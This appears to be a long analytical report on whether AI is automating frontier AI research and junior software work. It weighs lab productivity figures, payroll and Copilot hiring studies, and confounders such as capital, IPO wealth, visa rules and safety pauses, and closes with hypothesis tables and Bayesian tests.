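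These estimates are still fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other labs are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster.

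The estimates of Anthropic's gains get smaller as they move from code towards progress in AI.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 45 times |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with AI, compared with working without it | About 12 times |
| Pace of model improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 1.9 times |

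The three baselines differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to account for such a large gap. The staff estimates came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier company survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. Even accurate answers would describe individuals rather than the company, which wouldn't become 12 times as fast if its staff were all waiting for the same computers or decisions.

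### Which measure would change before hiring

The code share did change first for junior engineers. It had reached at least 70 per cent at Anthropic by January 2026, around the time the company began to want fewer juniors. Claude still led less than 1 per cent of research in February, so someone watching only the R&D Automation Index would have missed the change. This is one company's experience, but the order makes sense because writing code to someone else's specification is a large part of a junior engineer's job.

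The share of code written by AI can't serve as the same warning about experienced researchers. At 90 per cent it can't rise much further, and Anthropic kept adding experienced staff as the share rose. The pace of model improvement isn't much better as an early sign. That pace roughly doubled while people still directed most of the work, and METR needed months of benchmark scores and access to unreleased models to detect the change.

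A better early sign would be how much human time agents need to finish long research tasks. Suppose an agent does a task that would take a researcher eight hours. The researcher spends 20 minutes on instructions and final checks and has to step in twice, for 20 minutes each, so the task takes an hour of their time. If the agent no longer needs those interventions, the task takes only 20 minutes of the researcher's time. The agent writes all the code in both cases, but a lab that wanted no more research than before could do these tasks with a third of the people. Managers would notice their teams' spare time before changing their hiring plans.

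OpenAI's intervention rate is the closest published figure, although it records only whether someone stepped in, not for how long. Anthropic has a related measure, the share of sessions in which Claude succeeds without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this share rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Either figure could also improve because staff checked less carefully or gave agents easier work. To be useful as a warning, either figure would have to cover tasks of similar difficulty over time and include errors found later. CSET notes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, so a lab could stop publishing its figure when it became most informative.

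A hiring freeze among senior researchers would also require AI that can decide what to work on, and Anthropic's evidence for that ability is weaker than it looks from the headline result. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers' choices 64 per cent of the time, but this was across 129 moments that Anthropic had picked because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, a separate Claude judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. A lab with results like these still has good reason to hire people who usually choose well, even if they no longer write code.

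## What payroll and vacancy data show for software workers

Frontier labs employ only a few thousand people each, so their hiring doesn't show up in national statistics. Ordinary companies employ millions of programmers, and since late 2022 they have hired fewer young people for programming and other jobs that AI can partly do. If AI caused the decline, junior software jobs would be among the first where it visibly replaced people.

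### A gap among the youngest workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and software developers fell in the most exposed group. They then compared how employment had changed for people of different ages in each group.

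Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups therefore ended about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed at the start). Older workers had no comparable gap, which counts against a general fall in demand for these occupations, since that should also affect people of 45.

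The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13 per cent, and a later version reported 16 per cent. Both figures were adjusted for events at each company. On the simpler measure used in 2026, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months, not the six obtained by comparing the 2026 figure with the first version's 13 per cent.

The earlier adjustment compared more and less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month. If a bank cut all its hiring by a third after a bad quarter, the cut would affect both kinds of job equally and so would not affect the comparison. In the 2026 version, this method still points to a decline for young workers in exposed jobs, but the estimates are imprecise in some samples and changed noticeably when the researchers improved their data. The 19 per cent figure is easier to reproduce, but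 it includes any effects of company changes unrelated to AI.

Almost all of the gap comes from hiring. Companies replaced fewer of the young people who left exposed jobs, though young people in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than other young people did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Claude usage data to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside the AI. Young workers' employment fell only in the first group. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where working alongside the AI was common. This is what one would expect if AI substituted for beginners and complemented experienced staff.

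ADP's clients are not typical of the whole economy. In a large government survey, young people's employment grew only 2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points less in the ADP data. However, the two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Many software workers are in these industries, so the disagreement matters less for them than for the economy as a whole.

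### Interest rates, remote work and education

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing is expensive, companies tend to postpone projects that take years to pay off, and they may cut entry-level hiring first. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that it is a mistake to blame AI for the fall in young people's employment. At their suggestion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates could explain the fall. They also tested remote work and education. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group, using companies with records since 2018.

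| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Shortfall, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate. This test relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, when the effects were strongest in industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office jobs. But the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and started to fall, which is hard to explain if high rates were the main cause.

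Remote work might put companies off hiring beginners because beginners are harder to train and supervise remotely. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, the link remained. The profiles classify jobs by seniority, while the payroll data classify people by age, so a 35-year-old who has just become a programmer is junior in the profiles but not in the payroll data. It is still unclear which result is closer to the truth.

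Allowing for education changes the estimate by far the most. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and people whose education suffered during the pandemic may have been less attractive to employers when they graduated. If so, the smaller estimates that allow for education are better. But language models are particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn at university, so allowing for education could also remove part of AI's own effect. The estimate that allows for all three factors is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although its margin of error includes the unadjusted estimate of 18 points.

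### The hiring surge and the tax on software development

Technology companies hired rapidly during the pandemic and then cut back, so part of the decline could be a return to normal. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points. By November 2022, the fall had roughly reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 points came afterwards, over more than three years, which is a long time for a correction to continue after the gain was gone.

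American tax law also changed in 2022, so that companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. A start-up that earned $10 million and spent all of it on developers used to have no taxable profit. If it could deduct only $2 million in the first year, it would owe tax on the other $8 million, with no cash left to pay it. Such a company would have good reason to hire fewer programmers.

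Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same gap when they excluded computer occupations, and again when they excluded technology companies. The tax change and the technology slump therefore can't explain why young people lost ground in exposed jobs generally, though they might still explain a good part of the fall in junior programming jobs. The fall in junior customer-service jobs shows that something else was affecting young workers, but not how much it contributed to the fall in programming.

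In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used a monthly household survey to track the number of coders. They defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7 per cent of American workers. To remove the effect of whole industries growing or shrinking, they calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. With that adjustment, the number of coders grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before.

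The number of coders was still growing, though The Decoder reports that the growth rate had nearly halved. If the slowdown lasted a little over three years, there would be about 10 per cent fewer coders than the earlier trend implied. But the adjustment for industries doesn't account for the tax change, which made developers more expensive in every industry at about the same time.

### When companies bought a coding assistant

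One way around this problem is to compare companies that face the same taxes and interest rates but adopted AI at different times. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) does this for 5,425 large companies that used GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing software projects. The companies employ about 45 million people worldwide and account for roughly 38 per cent of technology-related employment in the United States. In January 2023, GitHub began selling them Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. By June 2025, 62 per cent of the companies had bought Copilot.

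Software engineering staff grew by about 1.8 per cent more at companies that adopted Copilot, but this simple comparison is misleading because those companies had been growing faster before they bought it. Raymond and Dillon therefore used the date each company was due to review its GitHub contract. The companies had agreed these dates before Copilot existed, and GitHub's sales staff could offer Copilot at the review. A company with a review in early 2023 was likely to adopt it sooner than a similar company with a review a year later, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

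A review raised the share of companies using Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points and reduced technical hiring by about 8 per cent. Only about one company in five adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those companies must have been much larger than 8 per cent. The change in hiring is −0.087 in logarithms, and dividing it by 0.193 gives −0.45, or a 36 per cent fall in technical hiring. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 per cent, so it is much clearer that hiring fell than by how much. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45 per cent. There was no detectable increase in departures.

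The method would fail if contract reviews reduced hiring in some other way, such as by prompting managers to look for savings across the technical department. But general cost-cutting would probably have reduced hiring of junior systems and infrastructure staff too, and that did not change. The fall was concentrated in jobs that consist largely of writing code, which is what Copilot helps with. This makes the study the strongest evidence so far that AI reduced junior hiring in software. Its data end in June 2025, before most companies had agents that could do long tasks on their own, so the effect of current tools could be quite different.

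Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found fewer people entering junior roles in American data from résumés and job advertisements. If companies that adopt AI tend to be growing already, as Copilot's buyers were, simply comparing them with other companies would be more likely to hide a fall in hiring than to show a false one. Job advertisements have become less reliable because generative AI makes them easy to write, and employers may post more of them without seriously intending to hire.

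### Where researchers find little effect

Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark is the main evidence on the other side. It covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 companies in 2023 and 2024 and found no significant effect of AI tools on wages or hours, according to Digital Applied (2026). A null result in a sample this large is good evidence that early chatbots did not quickly change their users' pay or hours. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because employers can hire fewer of them without changing the pay or hours of existing staff. The tools of 2023 and 2024 were also much less capable than coding agents.

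Unemployment figures can also miss a fall in hiring. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or stay at university, and neither choice adds to unemployment among programmers. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among people in occupations highly exposed to AI, and Fortune reports that a July update found no relative deterioration either. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in those occupations had fallen by about 14 per cent compared with 2022, according to City AM, though that result was only marginally statistically significant.

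SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says other studies have found similar effects on young workers in America and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, and companies take time to adopt a new tool and change their recruitment, so AI could hardly have caused much of any decline in 2022. It is a much more plausible cause of the widening gap since then.

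### Pay has barely moved

Young workers' pay has not fallen along with their employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI, in every age group. Starting salaries for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. People who stayed with the same employer got somewhat smaller real raises in more exposed jobs, but this was true of older staff too, and the differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

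Young software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, their base pay rose somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the difference later shrank. Fewer recruits and higher pay could indicate an obsolescence rent, but average pay can also rise because the mix of hires changes. If a company usually hires ten developers at $90,000 and ten at $130,000, the average is $110,000. If it stops hiring the lower-paid ten, the average rises by 18 per cent even though nobody has been offered more.

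Employers may also be slow to cut starting salaries, or AI may have made some junior jobs easier and others more demanding, with opposite effects on pay. Anyone watching only salaries would have missed the change. The payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI and make up much of the pay at a frontier lab.

### Interviews at 58 companies

Payroll and vacancy statistics don't show why a company hired fewer people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, ranging from AI start-ups to law firms, dental practices and a haulage company. About two-thirds of the companies said that AI had led them to hire fewer people than they otherwise would have. Only two described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated it, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output,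 Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Five had pushed out staff who refused to use AI, and ten had hired more people because of AI, mostly to install and support the tools.

Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90 per cent. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query databases themselves.

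Contractors fared worse than employees. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that nine companies cut contracted work, including software development, and that one financial company let go well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. Work that a company can describe precisely enough to send to a contractor is also easier to give to an AI system. Most of these cuts would not show up in payroll data on full-time employees, and those abroad would not appear in American statistics.

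The sample is weak evidence of how common any of this is. Anthropic chose companies from its own customers, and TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* points out that this leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave it up, or preferred a competitor. If 60 out of 100 companies kept Claude and two-thirds of those hired less, while the 40 that gave it up hired as before, the share of all companies hiring less would be 40 per cent, but a sample of customers would show two-thirds. Anthropic also sells Claude partly as a way to get more done with the same staff, and customers who had paid for it might want to believe it worked.

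The answers also depend on guessing how many people a company would have hired without AI. Six start-ups built around AI said they would need four times as many employees on average without it, a claim that is almost impossible to check. The interviews are more useful for showing how companies cut back. They fit the payroll data and the Copilot study, in which companies hired fewer people but didn't dismiss more.

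### How far this applies to frontier research

The evidence from ordinary software companies applies best to junior engineers at the labs, who also write a lot of code to someone else's specification. Wilmers and colleagues reported a fall in the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires. Copilot reduced junior hiring at thousands of companies that were neither AI labs nor preparing for a stock-market listing, so AI is a more believable cause of the change at Anthropic than it would be if we had only the company's own records.

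Demand for research probably differs from demand for ordinary software. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that in the past, better and cheaper software increased sales so much that companies needed more developers in total. Crane and Soto think this is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. A frontier lab uses its own research and doesn't have to wait for new products, so it may keep adding technical staff at a level of automation that would make an ordinary company stop hiring.

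AI research and ordinary programming are also limited by different skills. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) treats software as the profession in which AI's capabilities are furthest along. If it is right that engineers will keep their jobs, researchers should be safer still for now. However, a lab has more to gain from replacing a researcher paid $1 million a year than a company has from replacing a programmer paid $100,000. The lab also has the best AI systems first and the staff to adapt them. So although frontier research may be harder to automate than ordinary programming, labs could take less time to automate it once that becomes possible.

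None of these studies would detect that change at a lab. A payroll sample limited to companies with records since January 2021 leaves out employers that joined later, and even if it included every frontier lab, their few thousand researchers would be too few to noticeably affect totals for millions of workers. The payroll data can show whether AI has begun to replace experienced technical staff more widely. By June 2026 it had not done so on any visible scale. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups had grown by about 10 per cent since ChatGPT's release.

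## Other explanations for the same pay and hiring figures

Frontier labs have far more money than the ordinary companies in the payroll and Copilot studies, and many of their staff became rich in 2026. This wealth could change pay or hiring even at a lab whose AI did no research. A growing sales force, visa rules, employment law and pauses in training could also change them.

### Abundant capital

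When investors give labs more money, pay, hiring and spending on compute tend to rise together. 宁明亮 reports that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, over 70 per cent more than in 2025, and argues that high pay will last only as long as the buyers' cash does. Cash is not yet a constraint at Anthropic. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion, enough to cover its whole workforce for about 19 years at the third quarter's rate of recorded staff costs.

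When a company's valuation rises, so does the value of equity its staff received earlier. The paper gain on Anthropic's outstanding options was $98 billion at the end of June, according to International Business Times UK, and $119 billion three months later. NDTV Profit reported that 1.77 billion options were outstanding at the end of September. At the first day's closing share price of $97.17, the gain on those options would have been about $167 billion. That increase of $48 billion is about 28 times the staff costs recorded for the third quarter.

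A rising share price can make a company appear to value junior staff more than senior staff. According to The Business Times, Anthropic's options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. A junior employee with 100,000 of them would have gained about $9.7 million by the end of the first day of trading. A senior researcher who received $5 million of stock at the offer price of $83 would have held stock worth $5.9 million.

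A capital bust would lower pay and hiring without any change in what AI can do, and it could look like automation for a while. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts can't be cancelled, so if investors stopped funding the company, it would probably freeze hiring while its compute bill kept rising. 宁明亮 suggests watching for a quarter in which capital spending shrinks, free cash flow stays negative, technology companies issue less debt and lenders demand more interest from risky borrowers. A hiring freeze in such a quarter would more likely be due to a shortage of money than to automation.

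### Staff wealth after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates by the share marketplace Hill that about 5,100 of the company's 5,300 employees then held equity worth more than $1 million, and 2,800 held more than $10 million. Sacra estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower share price. Both sets of figures come from models, because Anthropic doesn't disclose what most individuals own.

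Wealth makes researchers more expensive to keep. Suppose a researcher will go on working only if a year's pay adds at least 5 per cent to their wealth. They would stay for $100,000 if they had $2 million, but once they had $20 million, the lab would have to pay them $1 million for the same work.

Unvested shares have the opposite effect. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said turnover at Anthropic had been very low because staff knew what they would lose by leaving, according to 24 часа's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията*. Low turnover before the listing is therefore weak evidence about how much Anthropic needed its researchers.

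The limits on when staff can sell shares offer a way to detect the wealth effect. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35 per cent after the 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, as coming after the first-quarter 2027 results, or by mid-May at the latest. If wealth is driving people out, departures should rise around these dates, mainly among those who joined early. There is no reason to expect departures caused by automation to follow the same timing.

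Such departures could also hide a fall in demand for researchers. If experienced people left and Anthropic replaced them, it would report many research hires even if the number of researchers stayed the same. The junior share of its existing staff would also rise, because most of the people leaving would be senior.

Going public could also widen the pay gap between stars and everyone else. Marcelo Ballve, Sacra's head of research, told Reuters that Anthropic would probably now reserve equity at hiring for top talent. Other recruits' packages would then shrink because the company had matured, but this would resemble the split between superstars and other researchers in some models of automation.

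### Growth in sales and product staff

Hiring for sales makes research look less important in company-wide figures. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related jobs rose in a year from 17 to 31 per cent of advertised roles at Anthropic, and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 per cent of advertised roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

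Research teams can grow even as research jobs make up a smaller share of a lab's job adverts. If a lab advertises 70 research jobs out of 350 and a year later advertises 80 out of 670, the research share falls from 20 to 12 per cent even though the lab is seeking more researchers.

Some of the new jobs are technical, which makes counts of technical staff harder to interpret. Jobs for engineers who help customers install and use AI rose from 5 to 11 per cent of Anthropic's advertised roles and from 11 to 17 per cent of OpenAI's. If a lab counts these engineers as technical staff, its technical hiring could grow even after research hiring had stopped. These jobs may also require experience, so they could lower the junior share of technical hires without AI replacing any junior staff.

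### Visa costs and limits

Since September 2025 the US government has tried to charge employers $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they bring from abroad. It extended the fee for another year in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*, though two federal judges have ruled against it. The annual visa lottery now also favours better-paid applicants, as Caldwell and Zaveri explain in *Companies stare down $100,000 fee with new H-1B visa rules*.

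These two changes affect the junior share differently. The lottery makes it harder to hire foreign beginners. The fee mostly doesn't apply to people already in the United States, and an immigration lawyer told Caldwell and Zaveri that her clients were prioritizing them, including recent graduates.

The $100,000 H-1B visa fee put many employers off. Registrations for the visa lottery fell by 38.5 per cent, from 343,981 to 211,600, according to BioSpace's *As H-1B visa changes keep coming, biopharmas adjust hiring approach*. But the fee is small next to a frontier researcher's pay. It adds 2.5 per cent to the cost of employing someone for four years at $1 million a year. The economist George Borjas calculated that even fees of $150,000 to $200,000 would not greatly reduce ordinary employers' demand for H-1B workers, according to Business Standard's *$100,000 H-1B visa fee may have cost Trump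 govt $20 million*.

Visa rules also don't explain the fall in junior hiring at Anthropic well. The junior share of its new technical staff had already dropped to 9 per cent by mid-2026, but winners of the first weighted visa lottery, held that March, normally couldn't start work on those visas until October.

Future rules could still distort the figures. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*, reports that the government proposed a separate H-1B visa fee of about $103,000 in August 2026, and that a Wharton economist warned it could push jobs overseas. If a lab moved research jobs from San Francisco to London, American records would show a decline even if the lab's total hiring was unchanged.

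### Non-competes and trade secrets

A non-compete agreement stops an employee from joining a rival for a period after leaving. California law makes most non-competes void, but English courts will enforce reasonable ones. Non-competes tend to lower pay at the lab that uses them, because its staff can accept fewer outside offers. A rival that wants to hire one of those staff may have to offer more to make up for the wait.

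Noncompete agreements also distort counts based on professional profiles. If 50 researchers leave a London lab under twelve-month noncompetes, their profiles will show 50 departures now and 50 arrivals elsewhere a year later. In between, frontier labs will seem to employ 50 fewer researchers.

Trade-secret law lowers the value of hiring someone for what they know about a rival's methods, because the new employer could be sued. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection $30 million not to contest its hiring of Inflection staff, which gives a rough idea of what avoiding such disputes is worth. Spread over as many as 70 hires, the payment comes to at least about $430,000 each, which is large compared with an ordinary salary but small compared with the largest offers of 2025. Legal rules also change slowly, so they can't easily explain why pay for top researchers jumped within weeks that summer.

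### Safety pauses in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September. OpenAI also held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

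A long pause could look much like automation in a lab's accounts. Research hiring would fall because the lab would need fewer new people to design and run training. Its compute bill would barely change, because many cloud contracts charge the same however much computing power the lab uses, so the labour share would fall. Outsiders would need a measure of the computing power the lab used to see that research had slowed.

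The pauses of 2026 were probably too short to affect hiring much. Recruiting a senior researcher can take months, and Anthropic had more than 600 open roles in early November, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. A year-long slowdown would probably affect it more. Anthropic wants such a slowdown to cover the whole industry and won't slow down alone, according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus. If the industry did slow down together, several labs might cut research hiring at about the same time, soon after a public agreement.

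Safety concerns could also raise some headcount and pay figures. A lab might hire more people to work on security and oversight, which would keep research headcount growing while model training slowed. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that safety work accounted for about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, so it has room to grow. Sam Altman has signalled that OpenAI won't list its shares while safety risks are mounting, so its recruits may ask for more stock than they would at Anthropic, where they can sell it on the open market.

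### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows what five hypotheses predict for a lab over about a year, if nothing else changes. Near-full automation means AI can do almost all research tasks, including choosing what to study. Partial automation means it does much of the coding and routine experimental work. The predictions for the race premium assume that a close contest has just begun or intensified.

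| Observation | Near-full automation | Partial automation | Race premium | Capital boom | Capital bust | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star pay | Falls | Rises | Rises sharply | Rises | Falls | Partial, race and boom; near-full and bust |
| Ordinary researcher pay | Falls | Rises for some roles, falls for others | Rises slightly | Rises | Falls | Race and boom; near-full and bust |
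| Research hires | Almost stop | Rise | Rise | Rise | Almost stop | Partial, race and boom; near-full and bust |
| Junior share of hires | Unclear, with so few hires | Falls | Little change | Little change | Falls | Partial and bust; race and boom |
| Labour share of research | Falls steeply | Falls | Rises at first | Unclear | Unclear | Near-full and partial |
| Research compute | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls after a delay | All except bust |

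Some entries are less certain than they look. Partial automation lowers the labour share in the simplest task model, but if the tasks are strong complements, it hardly changes the share until automation is well advanced. A race premium should raise the labour share at first, because labs can increase a pay offer in a day but often order compute more than a year ahead. Later, the extra compute could lower the share again. The prediction for research hires under partial automation assumes the lab still wants much more research.

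Record star pay, rapid hiring and growing compute, the most publicised figures, are evidence against near-full automation and a bust. They do little to distinguish between partial automation, a race and a boom, which all predict them. The junior share and the labour share are more useful for telling the hypotheses apart, and ordinary pay also helps if outsiders can break it down by role.

The hypotheses can also be true at the same time. A lab might be racing its rivals during a funding boom while AI writes most of its code. The useful comparison is then between a race and a boom with partial automation and the same race and boom without it.

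### Why a joint pattern is stronger evidence

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone gives partial automation a 20 per cent probability, a race and a boom 32 per cent each, and a bust 16 per cent. The "whole pattern" here is that star pay and research hires rise while the junior share and the labour share fall.

| Observation | Partial automation | Race premium | Capital boom | Capital bust | Average of the three rivals |
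|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star pay rises | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Whole pattern | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The average weights each rival explanation by its probability. The prior odds of partial automation are 0.25, a probability of 20 per cent. A rise in star pay has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.3 and the probability to about 23 per cent. The whole pattern has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.05, or 6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5 and the probability from 20 to 60 per cent.

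If partial automation is true, the whole pattern is half as likely as the rise in star pay alone. The pattern is still much better evidence of partial automation, because a race or a boom can easily raise star pay but seldom produces all four changes at once. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend combining their measures, because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

The joint pattern's strength as evidence also depends less on how likely each rival explanation is. If the person learns there has been no bust, only the race and the boom remain as rivals, and the probability of partial automation rises from 20 to about 24 per cent. Rising star pay then has a probability of 0.6 both under partial automation and, on average, under the rivals, so observing it no longer changes the odds. The whole pattern is still five times as likely under partial automation as under the rivals, so observing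 it raises the probability from 24 to about 61 per cent.

A pattern across several data series can look like stronger evidence than it is if forecasters choose it after seeing the data. If six series can each rise, fall or stay level, there are 729 possible combinations. Nearly any of them will look rare, and someone can usually find an explanation that fits. Forecasters should therefore write down the pattern they expect, and how likely it is under each competing explanation, before the figures come out.

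### Tests that could separate the explanations

Comparing pay by role within one lab removes many confounders, because everyone there has the same investors and share price. Suppose that in one year the lab raises its offers by 30 per cent for scientists who choose experiments, 5 per cent for engineers who mainly write code, and 20 per cent for event organisers. Plentiful capital or higher living costs could explain why offers rose for all three groups, but would not easily explain why they rose less for engineers than for event organisers, and most for scientists. A race premium would probably raise pay for both scientists and engineers.

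The comparison should use the value of new offers, since old equity would distort it. The comparison should work best at a lab that pays people in the same role alike. Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers in order to keep pay consistent in this way, so a change in pay for a whole role there is less likely to come from one rival's bid. Chan and colleagues also suggest using researchers' salaries or compute budgets to estimate how widely their performance varies, because useful AI tools could widen the differences between them.

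Comparing a lab's research hires with its growth in research compute would help distinguish automation from a boom, in which both should grow. If a lab adds 400 researchers and $2 billion of research compute in one year, then 500 researchers and $10 billion the next, its hires per billion dollars of added compute fall from 200 to 50. The drop could mean that AI agents are doing work that recruits would once have done, but it could also mean that experiments have become larger or that compute ordered long before has arrived. If agents are the reason, a growing share of the research compute should go to running them.

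The timing of changes in pay and hiring around new models could help distinguish automation from a race between labs. Automation should affect hiring after a lab's own staff start using a stronger model, which may be months before the public can. The extra pay that comes from labs competing for staff should respond more to a rival's release, as Meta's bidding did when it fell behind in 2025. A model that a lab uses internally but never sells would be especially informative, because it brings in no revenue that could pay for more staff. This test would require labs to disclose when internal use began, and frequent releases would make it hard to tell which model caused a change.

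Comparing labs that get strong internal models at different times can also help separate automation from other causes. Suppose the lab with the best model cuts research hiring from 500 people a year to 200, while an equally well-funded rival goes from 500 to 550. If the rival makes a similar cut a year later, when it has a comparable model, automation is the most likely cause. If both labs cut hiring at once, a shortage of money, an industry-wide pause or the end of the race would be more likely. The end of the race could affect both labs because, in the contest model, the premium fades for leader and follower once the lead is decisive.

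This comparison would have to count moves between labs separately. In 2025 engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, according to SignalFire's figures in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If 100 researchers move from one lab to another and their old employer replaces them with people from outside the frontier labs, the two labs record 200 hires in total, but only 100 people have joined frontier research. Hires from universities and other industries are a better measure of whether the labs still want more human researchers.
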